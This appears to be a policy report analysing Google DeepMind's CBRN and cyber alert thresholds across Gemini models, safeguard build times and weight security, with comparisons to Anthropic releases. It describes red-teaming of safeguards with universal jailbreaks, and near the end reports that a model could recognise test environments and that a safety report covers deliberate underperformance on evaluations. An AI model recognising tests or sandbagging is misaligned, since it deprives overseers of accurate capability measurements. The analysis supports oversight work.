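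The testing had changed too. Google DeepMind said its "evolving evaluations process" had made it better at finding areas of significant uplift, and it added in-depth red-teaming for Deep Think. Some of the apparent jump could therefore have come from more thorough testing. If so, Gemini 2.5 Pro might have set off the alert under the same tests, and the company would have been warned earlier. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, argued that developers had never shown that the previous generation of models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, lacked dangerous biological capabilities.

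Uncertainty in the evidence may explain much of the rest. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that the company includes a safety margin for the limits of its threat models and tests when it decides whether a model may have reached a CCL. If the company cannot rule out that a model has reached the CCL, it applies safeguards accordingly. A "cannot rule out" finding can therefore mean that a model is close to the danger level, or that the tests are too imprecise to show how far away it is. The company later concluded that Deep Think had not reached the CCL.

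It also had reasons for doubt at the time, noting that a real attack requires restricted materials, specialised skills and success at several difficult steps. But it launched Deep Think before the external testers had finished, treating the model as if it might have reached the CCL and basing the release on a safety case that its safeguards dealt with the risks it had identified. In July 2026 Helen King, the company's vice president of responsibility, gave the general rule in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026): if a model were reaching a CCL and the company lacked appropriate safeguards, "then we would not be launching".

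### The safeguards at launch

Google DeepMind based its safeguards on threat models, which describe how an actor with few resources might try to cause a mass casualty event. Internal and external specialists identified the bottlenecks in each threat model, which are the complex steps that an attack requires. The company then focused on blocking help that would matter for an attack, which lets Deep Think answer more ordinary scientific questions.

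When a user seeks such help, safeguards in the model and the system around it are meant to prevent dangerous answers. Usage limits slow repeated attempts. To catch misuse that gets through, an automated system later reviews usage and flags suspicious conversations for human reviewers, including CBRN specialists, to examine. Because this review does not have to run in real time, the company can use slower and more powerful methods. Reviewers can then have abusive accounts restricted or disabled.

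The design relies on Google DeepMind's reasoning that an attacker would need many exchanges with the model to make substantial progress, and that each exchange adds a chance of detection. The argument is weaker for an attacker who needs help with only one or two bottlenecks, or who spreads requests over several accounts. The company also had red teams attack the safeguards, including with universal jailbreaks, which work on many requests, and jailbreaks tailored to a single request. Its Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal body, reviewed the resulting safety case before the launch.

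The company had already aligned its protections for the model weights with RAND's Security Level 2, which version 2.0 recommended for this CCL. It had reasoned in that version that low-resourced actors were unlikely to be able to steal the weights. Stein-Perlman found the company's claim to have reached Level 2 "totally credible" but considered Level 3 appropriate, because more capable criminals could steal a model and publish it for people who could not have stolen it themselves. The current framework's Level 2+ is closer to his position.

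All these safeguards were in place on the day the public learned of the alert, so work on them must have begun earlier. Google's launch announcement referred to "planned mitigations for critical capability levels", but the company has not published when it started work on each safeguard or when its experts concluded that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold.

Work on the safeguards could have started at several earlier points. Filters, monitoring and account bans also help against other kinds of misuse, so some of the system may already have existed. Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off a cyber alert, which led the company to speed up its cyber safeguards. Staff may also have been working from the framework's list of CCLs without waiting for an alert, which would fit Shah and Farquhar's recollection that the framework prompted an early start. Unless the company built and tested everything in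 the short time between its CBRN findings and the launch, much of the work preceded the CBRN alert. The case is therefore better evidence for preparing before a model reaches a CCL than for the notice an alert provides.

The gradual release also limited the number of people who could misuse the model while it was unclear whether it had reached the CCL. Google opened Deep Think to paying subscribers first and planned to give trusted testers API access in the following weeks. On launch day it also gave a small group of mathematicians and academics a slower version that had reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. The model card has no separate CBRN results for that version.

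### Reactions and missing details

Google's launch announcement did not mention the CBRN alert and directed readers to the model card for details of safety testing. Some coverage then confused the alert threshold with the CCL. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reported that the model "may have reached" the alert threshold, which it described as the ability to give significant help to low-resourced actors who wanted weapons of mass destruction. That description is close to the definition of the CCL. Google DeepMind was sure that the model had reached the alert threshold but unsure whether it had reached the CCL.

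The company did publish the alert promptly, in a card available on launch day. Version 2.0 did not require this. It committed the company only to "aim to share information" with governments if a model at a CCL posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The company had been slower to report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In late August, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (Nolan, 2025) reported that 60 UK lawmakers had signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing that model without key safety information.

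Outside criticism focused on the safeguards. Within about three months, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their best models might have dangerous biological capabilities, so their claims of safety now depended on protections that outsiders could not inspect. Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic had outlined a reasonable plan and given decent evidence that it was robust, though neither had published a complete safety case. He wrote that Google DeepMind's card had "almost no information about its safeguards". The card did not even specify whether the company used classifiers, which are programs that detect and block harmful outputs. He was harsher about xAI, calling its claims dubious. Stein-Perlman regards misuse through a company's own service as a fairly small risk compared with stolen weights or misaligned models, but he thinks how companies handle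 it shows how honest and prepared they are likely to be on harder problems.

Google DeepMind withheld its threat models to prevent misuse, which is a good reason for leaving out attack scenarios but a weaker one for omitting how often jailbreaks got past the safeguards, how much uplift the experts estimated, or which of the four weapon types caused the most concern. Stein-Perlman suspected that the concern was mainly about biology. The company also did not say what evidence it would have needed to conclude definitely that the model had or had not reached the CCL.

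*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a checklist for what developers should disclose about chemical and biological tests. When Reed and colleagues applied it to three reports from the spring of 2025, the one on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any single test, even with partial credit. None of the three developers had stated what results would have changed its conclusions. Where details are too sensitive to publish, Reed and colleagues suggest that the developer show them to an independent party, who can then vouch for them publicly. But the first version of the checklist covers only benchmarks, not red-teaming, so Google DeepMind could have satisfied every item without disclosing anything more about the expert exercise that led to the alert.

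## What followed the alerts, from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 4

By November 2025, Google DeepMind had concluded that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was below the CBRN critical capability level (CCL) after all. Its next two leading models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not reach even the lower CBRN alert threshold. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached that threshold in August 2026. The cyber alert, which Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first to trigger, stayed on throughout.

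On 30 September 2026 Google said it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google reportedly could not rule out that Argon had reached the CCLs for both CBRN and cyber.

The dates below come from Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index that gives the date the company published or last updated each card.

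| Model | Date of card | CBRN | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 June 2025 | Below the alert | At the alert, below the CCL |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | At the alert, CCL not ruled out until later analysis | At the alert, below the CCL |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Below the alert | At the alert, below the CCL |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 | Relied on Gemini 3 Pro's results | Relied on Gemini 3 Pro's results |
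| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | Below the alert | At the alert, below the CCL |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | Relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro's results | Below the CCL after extra tests |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July 2026 | Relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro's results | Below the CCL after extra tests |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | At the alert, below the CCL and the TCL | At the alert, below the CCL |
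| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | CCL reportedly not ruled out | CCL reportedly not ruled out |

Three of these models did not get a full assessment of their own. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* describes that model as less capable than Gemini 3 Pro and relies on Gemini 3 Pro's results. The cards for the next two Flash models, *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), rely on Gemini 3.1 Pro in the same way. Google DeepMind judged that neither model had "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" in the areas its framework covers.

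That judgment mattered a good deal because the newer models were much better at other things. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 49 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 12 percent. Programming skill matters little for biology but quite a lot for hacking, and Google DeepMind ran additional cyber tests on both Flash models.

### How Gemini 3 Pro came in below the CBRN alert

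Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro with the same kinds of test it had used on Deep Think. For the red-teaming, it divided each attack scenario into stages and gave the experts a short summary of what the internet alone would provide at each one. The experts then tried to get something better from the model. They found minimal uplift for all four types of weapon. In biology, chemistry and radiology, the model mainly saved time by pulling together public information. Its nuclear answers were generally accurate and usable but contained little that wasn't already online.

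Outside testers reached similar conclusions. Those who examined chemical and biological risks found that the model could save time for people with technical training, but was little help, and sometimes a hindrance, to people with less. Those who examined radiological and nuclear risks rated its potential for misuse "moderate", the second of four levels on a scale that ends at "catastrophic".

Google DeepMind also counted preliminary results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories among the evidence that Gemini 3 Pro would not give dangerous uplift, although the trial used an older Gemini model. The Frontier Model Forum coordinated the trial and helped to fund it. Novices worked on physical laboratory tasks related to a biological threat. Some had only the internet, while others also had language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The trial provided a controlled comparison, which red-teaming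 lacks, and covered practical laboratory skills that written tests miss.

Gemini 3 Pro scored significantly higher than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, particularly on questions about cloning, and about the same on virology troubleshooting. Yet Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, which Deep Think had reached three and a half months earlier.

One possible explanation is that Deep Think gave more useful help because it spends longer on each problem, but the next assessment counts against this. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the company focused its tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro on the model's Deep Think mode. The model gave "highly accurate and actionable information" but not instructions that were new, complete or detailed enough for the critical stages of an attack, so it too stayed below the alert. The other obvious explanation is that the company rewrote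 its framework in September 2025, between the assessments of Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro.

### Recalibration or a moved line

The rewrite based the CBRN CCL on expected harm instead of an attacker's added ability. A simple way to estimate expected harm is to multiply the number of people who would attempt an attack by the increase in each person's chance of success and by the damage a successful attack would do.

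Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1 to 2 percent, and a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. The model adds 100 expected deaths per decade if one person makes an attempt in that time, and 2,000 if twenty people do. Its capabilities are the same in both cases, but it might cross a threshold for severe harm only in the second.

This has some merit as a measure of risk. A developer that looks only at capability may apply its strictest rules to a model that would have little effect on the world. Google DeepMind made roughly this argument when it said the updated framework was "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". But no test of a model can establish how many people will attempt an attack, and the company calls its estimates of harm "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data".

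Several facts support the company's account. The new definition covers attackers with medium resources as well as low ones, and that change alone makes the CCL easier to reach. Gemini 3 Pro still reached the cyber alert after the rewrite. The CBRN alert came back within a year, so the company had not made it impossible to reach. Google DeepMind also kept its CBRN safeguards on for Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution, so it gained less from the change than if it had switched them off.

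The timing of the change is one reason to be suspicious of it. Google DeepMind changed its definition of the alert threshold within two months of its first CBRN alert, and the next leading model it assessed, Gemini 3 Pro, was below the new threshold. The company could then release the model without a safety case showing that its safeguards contained a risk at the level of the CCL. Google DeepMind has published neither the old threshold nor the new one, so nobody outside the company can measure how much they differ.

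The company could settle much of this by also judging Deep Think under the new version of the framework and Gemini 3 Pro under the old one. So far, Deep Think has reached the alert under the old version, and Gemini 3 Pro has not reached it under the new one. If Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the old alert, then it missed the new one because the definition changed. Otherwise, the change made no difference to that model.

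The later finding that Deep Think had been below the CCL is open to similar doubts. Google DeepMind said that "subsequent analysis" had confirmed this, but did not say whether it had used the old definition or the new one. Outside testers could have vouched for some of the evidence, but the company did not name them. Commentary on Zvi Mowshowitz's AI blog objected to the testers' anonymity and suggested that known testers could at least confirm the basic facts when a model came out.

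The new definition may well be better and also have shifted the threshold in the company's favor. A developer that changes its threshold can avoid much of the suspicion of self-interest by reassessing its last model under the new rule and publishing both results.

### Gemini 3.7 Flash at the alert but below the TCL

Another model set off the CBRN alert in August 2026. Its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), placed it at the alert threshold for the CBRN CCL but ruled out "with reasonable confidence" that it had reached the CBRN tracked capability level (TCL). These results look contradictory because the TCL marks the lesser harm, so a model might be expected to reach it before coming near the CCL.

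However, the TCL concerns the risk from the current model, whereas the alert concerns the risk from a later one. If models are improving fast, a company can have good reason to worry about the next one while the current one is still fairly harmless.

The type of evidence also differed. In red-teaming, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave modest uplift over the web on average, but a minority of the experts got accurate, usable information from it for every step of an attack in both scenarios they tested. The company raised the alert because of that minority's results. It ruled out the CCL because the average scores were modest and the experts had to steer the model explicitly to get certain details, which someone without their training might not know how to do.

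A made-up scoring rule shows how both findings can be true. Ten experts rate how much the model helps them on a scale from 0 to 10. The company raises the alert if any expert gives at least 7, and considers a capability level reached if the average is at least 5. If two experts give 8 and eight give 2, the model reaches the alert threshold, but its average of 3.2 is well short of the capability level.

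Two of the card's statements remain hard to reconcile. For the CCL, it says some experts obtained usable information across the "full harm journey", or the whole path to an attack, but for the TCL, it says the model lacked the expert knowledge and practical depth needed "to complete priority harm journeys". The company may have had different scenarios in mind for the two levels, or it may have judged the TCL by what an attacker could do without expert steering, but the card doesn't specify which.

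For CBRN, the first published warning under the April 2026 framework came from the alert, which requires less of the company than a TCL does, although TCLs had seemed the firmer way to start early.

It is also unclear when Google's models crossed the alert threshold. Gemini 3.7 Flash came out 23 days after Gemini 3.6 Flash, the model it is based on. It scored 82.1 percent on LABBench2, a newer benchmark of biology research tasks, up from its predecessor's 76.1 percent. That improvement may have taken it over the threshold. But Gemini 3.6 Flash had not been given a full CBRN assessment, which might have shown that it had already reached the threshold.

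The published full assessments of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash were 25 weeks apart, so the warning could have been up to 25 weeks late. The safety buffer is meant to cover such a gap, and it did here, because Gemini 3.7 Flash passed the alert threshold but not the CCL.

### What the cyber tests measure

Google DeepMind's cyber tests grew out of work by its researchers. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) argued that existing tests were ad hoc, that testers did not reason systematically about the phases of an attack, and that the results gave defenders little idea of where to focus.

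In its threat modelling for Gemini 3 Pro, the company studied how far AI could reduce the cost of a major cyberattack. Staff examined more than ten of the highest-impact attacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and self-spreading worms. They divided each attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final actions. For each attack, one or two specialists estimated what each phase had cost, and staff estimated how much of that phase AI could foreseeably automate.

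The potential saving from automating a phase of an attack is proportional to that phase's share of the total cost. If reconnaissance accounts for 10 percent of the cost and a model automates all of it, the attacker saves at most 10 percent. If developing the attack software accounts for 50 percent and the model automates half of that, the attacker saves up to 25 percent. The actual saving is smaller because the attacker also has to pay to run the model.

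Once the company accounted for running costs, Gemini 3.1 Pro did considerably worse in Deep Think mode than without it. Even with a large amount of computing per problem, Deep Think mode showed no sign of greater cyber ability. More thinking time therefore doesn't always bring a model closer to a CCL, although the company had tested Gemini 2.5 Deep Think separately partly because of its longer thinking time.

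The company and an outside partner built a "key skills" benchmark of 50 challenges to measure the skills involved. It covers reconnaissance, building hacking tools, using existing tools, and staying hidden. Each challenge tests one bottleneck, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability, and the model has to capture a "flag" to show it succeeded. Twelve are hard enough for an experienced professional.

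The model can run commands and Python scripts, search the web, and revise its plans. Testers give it 10 to 200 attempts at each challenge and count the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds. Cybersecurity experts then review the results and decide whether the model has reached the CCL.

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges. On two of them it found an unintended shortcut, but the experts read the transcripts and concluded that it could probably have solved them properly, so the company counted both as solved.

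Google DeepMind's model cards give two figures for the hard challenges that Gemini 2.5 models solved, 4 of 12 and 6 of 12. The difference could come from the model versions, the testing setup or the number of attempts. A model with a 1 percent chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 10 percent chance of solving a challenge within 10 attempts and an 87 percent chance within 200. Two or three such challenges could account for the whole difference. Readers comparing scores between cards therefore need to know how many attempts each model had.

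Google DeepMind may also have raised the alert threshold after Gemini 2.5 Pro. It wrote that solving 11 challenges "takes Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold", although Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached the cyber alert with a much lower score. Or the company may only have meant that the new model was above the same threshold too.

Only one hard challenge in the original set remained unsolved, so the set could no longer measure much further progress. Google DeepMind had expected this and had worked with the same partner on 13 harder challenges. Each simulates a full attack, in which the model might have to explore a system, exploit a weakness, map the network behind it and then exploit a second weakness. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and Google DeepMind took this preliminary result as confirmation that the model was below the CCL.

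The same model could handle most of the separate tasks that professionals find difficult, but could not combine them into a complete attack. That failure is good evidence that it could not carry out such an attack alone. It is weaker evidence about how much the model could help a person who uses it for some steps and does the rest themselves. The cyber CCL covers this kind of uplift too.

The score on a test that counts only complete attacks can also stay at zero while the skills involved improve, and then rise quickly. Suppose an attack has four stages and a model has a 20 percent chance of getting through each. It completes the attack in about 0.16 percent of attempts, so it has less than a 2 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If its chance at each stage rises to 50 percent, it completes the attack in about 6 percent of attempts and has a nearly 50 percent chance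 of succeeding at least once in ten. Measuring progress through each stage would give earlier warning than counting completed attacks.

### The lead times so far

No Gemini model has definitely reached the CBRN or cyber CCL. Google reportedly could not rule out that Argon had reached either one, so Argon is the closest available end point for measuring lead times. If that report is right, the published dates give the following intervals.

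| Alert | Days until Google announced Argon's restricted release | Days until the date of Argon's card |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 460 | 473 |
| CBRN, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 425 | 438 |
| CBRN, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 48 | 61 |

These figures are approximate because the company discovers results before publishing them. The cyber interval may be longer than the table shows, since Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) was already out by 9 May. The end date is also approximate, because staff must have had some idea of Argon's abilities before Google announced the restrictions on 30 September. Two weeks after that announcement, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's approach to the model's safety.

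For CBRN, the first alert came about 14 months before Argon and the second about two months before. A team that needed eight months to build safeguards would have finished six months early if it had started at the first alert, and six months late if it had waited for the second. A company would have had the full 14 months only if it kept working after Gemini 3 Pro scored below the alert threshold. Google DeepMind kept CBRN safeguards on its models throughout that period, but the framework did not require it to keep preparing for the CCL while its models were below the threshold. A company that followed only the formal status of each new model would have had about two months.

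The second alert probably came too late to affect how Google trained Argon. Training a leading model and testing it before release usually takes months, so Argon's weights may well have existed by the time Google DeepMind reported on Gemini 3.7 Flash. Google could still prepare its deployment safeguards and restrict the release. But security for the weights has to be ready by the end of training, so that work would have needed to start earlier.

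The 14-month figure is also weak because it treats "cannot rule out" as the end of the lead time for Argon, although Google DeepMind said the same of Deep Think on the day it announced the first alert. By that standard, there was no lead time. The figure is 14 months only because the company later decided that Deep Think had been below the CCL. A later analysis could also find that Argon was below the CCL, which would make the lead time longer.

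The company cannot plan around a correction that comes months later, so the interval that matters for deciding when safeguards must be ready ends at the first "cannot rule out" finding. Historians of AI progress may prefer the interval that ends when a model actually reached the CCL.

Such findings may also become more common as models learn to recognise tests. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.7 Flash could tell when it was in a testing environment, though it could not get around the restrictions. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its CBRN assessment. A low score is less reassuring if the model may be underperforming on purpose, so the company may be unable to rule out that it has reached a CCL even when its measured ability has hardly changed.

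### An alert that stays on

After Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the cyber alert, Google DeepMind published six more findings that a model was below the cyber CCL, from Deep Think to Gemini 3.7 Flash. The alert flags only that a model might soon reach the CCL, so none of these findings could have shown that it was wrong.

A stated probability would make the warning easier to check. If the company had put the chance of reaching the CCL at 30 percent before each new finding, and the chances were independent, the chance of six findings in a row that it had not been reached would have been about 12 percent, which would be a reason to wonder whether the estimate was too high. Stating a probability would also let the company report that the chance of reaching the CCL had risen, say from 10 percent to 40, while the alert stayed the same.

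A standing alert can keep a company from relying entirely on an older model's results. Google did not fully assess Gemini 3.5 Flash or Gemini 3.6 Flash, but it gave them extra cyber tests because earlier models in the series had reached the cyber alert. It ran no extra tests for CBRN, where the previous full assessment had found no alert.

The alert may also have kept work on safeguards going. The card for Gemini 3.6 Flash reports stronger protection against CBRN and cyber misuse, and Gemini 3.7 Flash came with further updates. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, the card for the model that followed in September 2026, also mentions recent improvements to these safeguards. The company has not published how much of this work it would have done without an alert. It improved CBRN safeguards for Gemini 3.6 Flash when no current model was at the CBRN alert, so the alert cannot have been the only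 reason.

An alert that every new model reaches is of little use for measuring how close a model is to the CCL. Google DeepMind could add a second threshold based on the harder cyber challenges, such as the first complete attack or a set number of completed stages. Crossing it would give the company new information and a reason to speed up its preparations. If the company raised the existing threshold instead, it would lose the extra tests that the old alert still triggers.

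## How long the safeguards take to build

The eight-month build time in the earlier examples was invented. A realistic figure has to cover seven kinds of work, from threat modelling to securing the model weights, some of which can be done at the same time while others must be done in sequence. Developers publish launch dates far more often than the dates they began building safeguards, so any estimate rests partly on assumptions.

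### What each safeguard has to wait for

| Work | What has to come first | How much can happen before the new model exists |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Specialists who know how attacks work | Most of it |
| Training data and classifiers | Threat models | Most of it, except detectors that read the model's internal activity |
| Usage monitoring with expert review | Threat models to set it up, precise detectors to run it at full scale | The tools and the hiring |
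| Account enforcement | Monitoring, and some way of identifying users | Nearly all of it |
| Red-teaming and repair | A working set of safeguards | Early rounds, on an older model |
| Weight security | Facilities, hardware and staff | All of it, because it has to be ready when training ends |
| Vetted access | Agreements with trusted users | Everything except handing over the model |

Threat modelling comes first because it determines which requests the other safeguards should catch. It depends more on experts than on the new model. But a new model can make an old threat model too narrow, and experts can't finish a threat model in advance if it depends on an ability that nobody expected. In its June 2026 launch announcement for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic said it had long blocked only a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons. It was no longer certain that this was enough, partly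 because it had become worried about well-resourced attackers and partly because models had improved at real scientific tasks. In one test, the model behind Fable 5 did better than specialised models at predicting how genetic changes would affect a virus used to deliver gene therapies, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task.

Anthropic's classifiers are separate from the main model. When one flags a request to Fable 5, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Engineers can train such a classifier on examples of harmful and harmless requests before the new model is ready, and adapt it for later models. Google DeepMind's probes read the activity inside one model, so engineers must refit them once a new model's weights exist.

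A classifier also has to let harmless requests through, and Anthropic put off part of that work to release Fable 5 sooner. It sent most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker model, including ordinary scientific ones. The safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, and Anthropic planned to narrow them after launch. A developer that wanted to serve biologists properly from the first day would have needed more time.

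Precision matters even more for usage monitoring, because specialists have to read what the system flags. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, the system flags 1 percent of them, and a specialist can read 50 a day. The developer then needs 200 specialists. If better detectors reduce the share to 0.05 percent, the developer needs ten. Staff can write the review software and recruit specialists while engineers improve the detectors, but they can't run the review at full scale until the number of flags is manageable.

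With Fable 5, Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, to help it find attacks spread over many requests. A company can prepare such a policy early, but the traffic accumulates only as people use the model. None of the public cases includes a separate duration for threat modelling or for account enforcement (restricting and banning abusive users). Enforcement is probably quick to set up for a company that already bans users for other kinds of abuse.

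Red-teamers need a safeguard to attack, so their testing comes late. In Anthropic's outside bug bounty for the Fable 5 cyber classifiers, more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak. Ten people working full time could do 1,000 hours of testing in two and a half weeks. Repairs are harder to speed up by adding people, because engineers have to fix each weakness before testers can try again. If each round takes two weeks of attacks and two weeks of repairs, three rounds take 12 weeks, however many testers there are.

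More testing might also have found more weaknesses. The UK government's AI Security Institute made progress toward a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 during a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent all such jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely. Developers therefore have to decide when to stop testing, and that decision affects the build time as much as the engineering does.

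### Security for the weights

Security probably takes longest, because much of it depends on buildings, hardware and staff. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 2 should stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals, Level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders, Level 4 the standard operations of leading state hackers, and Level 5 the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority.

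RAND's benchmarks list measures without schedules, but RAND warns that some of the work "may require years to implement". Level 2 consists mainly of applying good industry practice everywhere. For Level 3, a developer has to limit who can reach the weights, make those people work through restricted software, and pay an elite outside team to attack the system. At Level 4, the most important protections have to be in hardware, which may mean changing how data centres are set up. Level 4 also includes confidential computing, which protects the weights while chips are using them. This technology was not ready for production in mid-2024, so a developer that needed it then would have had to wait for its suppliers. RAND considered Level 5 impossible at the time.

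RAND generally recommends putting one level properly in place before investing in the next. A developer that has to climb several levels within a few years should start the slow measures from the higher levels in parallel with work on the lower ones. Suppose Level 3 takes 12 months and Level 4 takes another 12, but Level 4 also requires hardware that takes 18 months to arrive. Ordering the hardware on the first day, rather than after reaching Level 3, lets the developer reach Level 4 in month 24 instead of month 30.

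The published timelines for Level 5 are untested targets. Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report, proposed a two-to-three-year national programme coordinated by the US government in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of 43 security controls, aims for Level 5 by 2028 or 2029 and begins with the facilities, hardware and workforce that developers have to plan years ahead.

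How much work remains also depends on a developer's current security level, which companies don't publish. The speaker in *Security*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most leading developers were finishing Level 2 and moving toward Level 3. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on what Levels 1 and 2 require, but they disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the Level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Estimates of build time are therefore less reliable for higher levels.

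### What the launch dates show

In February 2025, Anthropic warned that its next model might well need stronger safeguards against misuse for CBRN weapons. It activated them about three months later, in May, when it released Claude Opus 4. In June 2025, OpenAI said it expected coming models to reach the level it calls High for biology. About a month later, in July, it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in that field.

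Neither interval measures how long the safeguards took to build. Anthropic had already made progress on its safeguards and published research on the classifiers involved before it gave its warning. OpenAI's notice described safeguards it was already using. If a company works on safeguards for four months before its warning and three months after it, then launches, the work has taken seven months but the public dates are only three months apart. The interval can also overstate the building time, since a company may finish its safeguards before the model is ready.

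A third case comes closer to showing that safeguards determined the release date. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It said it hoped to offer similar capabilities to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the general release of Fable 5 followed on 9 June. The gap between the two releases was between six and ten weeks, depending on the day in April.

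This interval is also a low estimate of how long safeguards take to build, because Anthropic was extending classifiers it already ran on other models and accepted overly broad blocking to finish sooner. But Fable 5 was a newer model than Mythos Preview, so some of the wait may have been for the model. Access was also interrupted by a shutdown, which The Next Web dates to 12 June, and Anthropic later restored the service.

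### When safeguards are late

A developer whose safeguards aren't ready can limit who gets the model. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), Google's announcement of the model on 30 September 2026, described it as "rolling out soon". Access began with a select group of trusted cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind Program, who got the model without its cyber guardrails, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026). Paying API customers and AI Ultra subscribers were next in line, but *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that Google had confirmed no date for a general launch.

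A release with late safeguards would look like this, but that doesn't prove Argon's were late. A company with finished safeguards might also give defenders access first, so that they could find and patch software flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

Vetted access is a useful stopgap because the developer can remove the safeguards in one field and keep them in others. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for its Glasswing partners but kept the biology and chemistry ones, and it planned the reverse for selected biology researchers. But the number of users stays small. Glasswing had about 50 organisations before Anthropic expanded it in June 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Vetted access also doesn't protect the weights from theft, so it can't make up for late security.

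The other option is to hold the model back. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, described several delays that the company had accepted. It had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which pushed back some launches. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Less than six months earlier, Anthropic had judged its classifiers robust enough for Fable 5. Safeguards that are adequate for one model may need more work for the next, so a developer has to allow for build time with each new model.

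Anthropic had also limited the use of one frontier model by its own staff while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

Separately from the release pause, Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the essay's passage on the delay, which gives the main purposes as better security for the weights and better alignment. Security has to be ready by the time the finished weights exist, so starting training later also delays that deadline. Amodei was prepared to extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

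One commenter on that post asked whether the pause was real or whether Anthropic had finished training one set of models and would use the time to refine them. Outsiders can't easily tell, and if the pause was going to happen anyway, Anthropic gave up little. Amodei presented it as a sacrifice. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

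### A worked critical path

In project planning, the critical path is the longest chain of tasks that have to follow one another, and it determines the earliest date the project can finish. In the calculation below, work begins on the day of the alert. In the fast case, the developer extends an existing system, and in the slow case, it has to build most of the system. All figures are in months.

| Work | Can begin after | Fast case | Slow case | Basis |
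|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | The alert | 1 | 2 | Assumption |
| Training data and classifiers | Threat modelling | 2 | 4 | Fast case from Anthropic's April to June 2026 interval, slow case assumed |
| Monitoring and expert review | Threat modelling | 1 | 2 | Assumption |
| Account enforcement | Monitoring | 0.5 | 1 | Assumption |
| Red-teaming and repair | Classifiers and enforcement | 1 | 3 | Assumption of one or three monthly rounds |
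| Final tests on the new model | Red-teaming, and the end of training | 0.5 | 1 | Assumption |
| Vetted access | The alert | 1 | 2 | Assumption |
| Weight security, about one level higher | The alert | 6 | 18 | Assumption, guided by RAND's warning about measures that take years |

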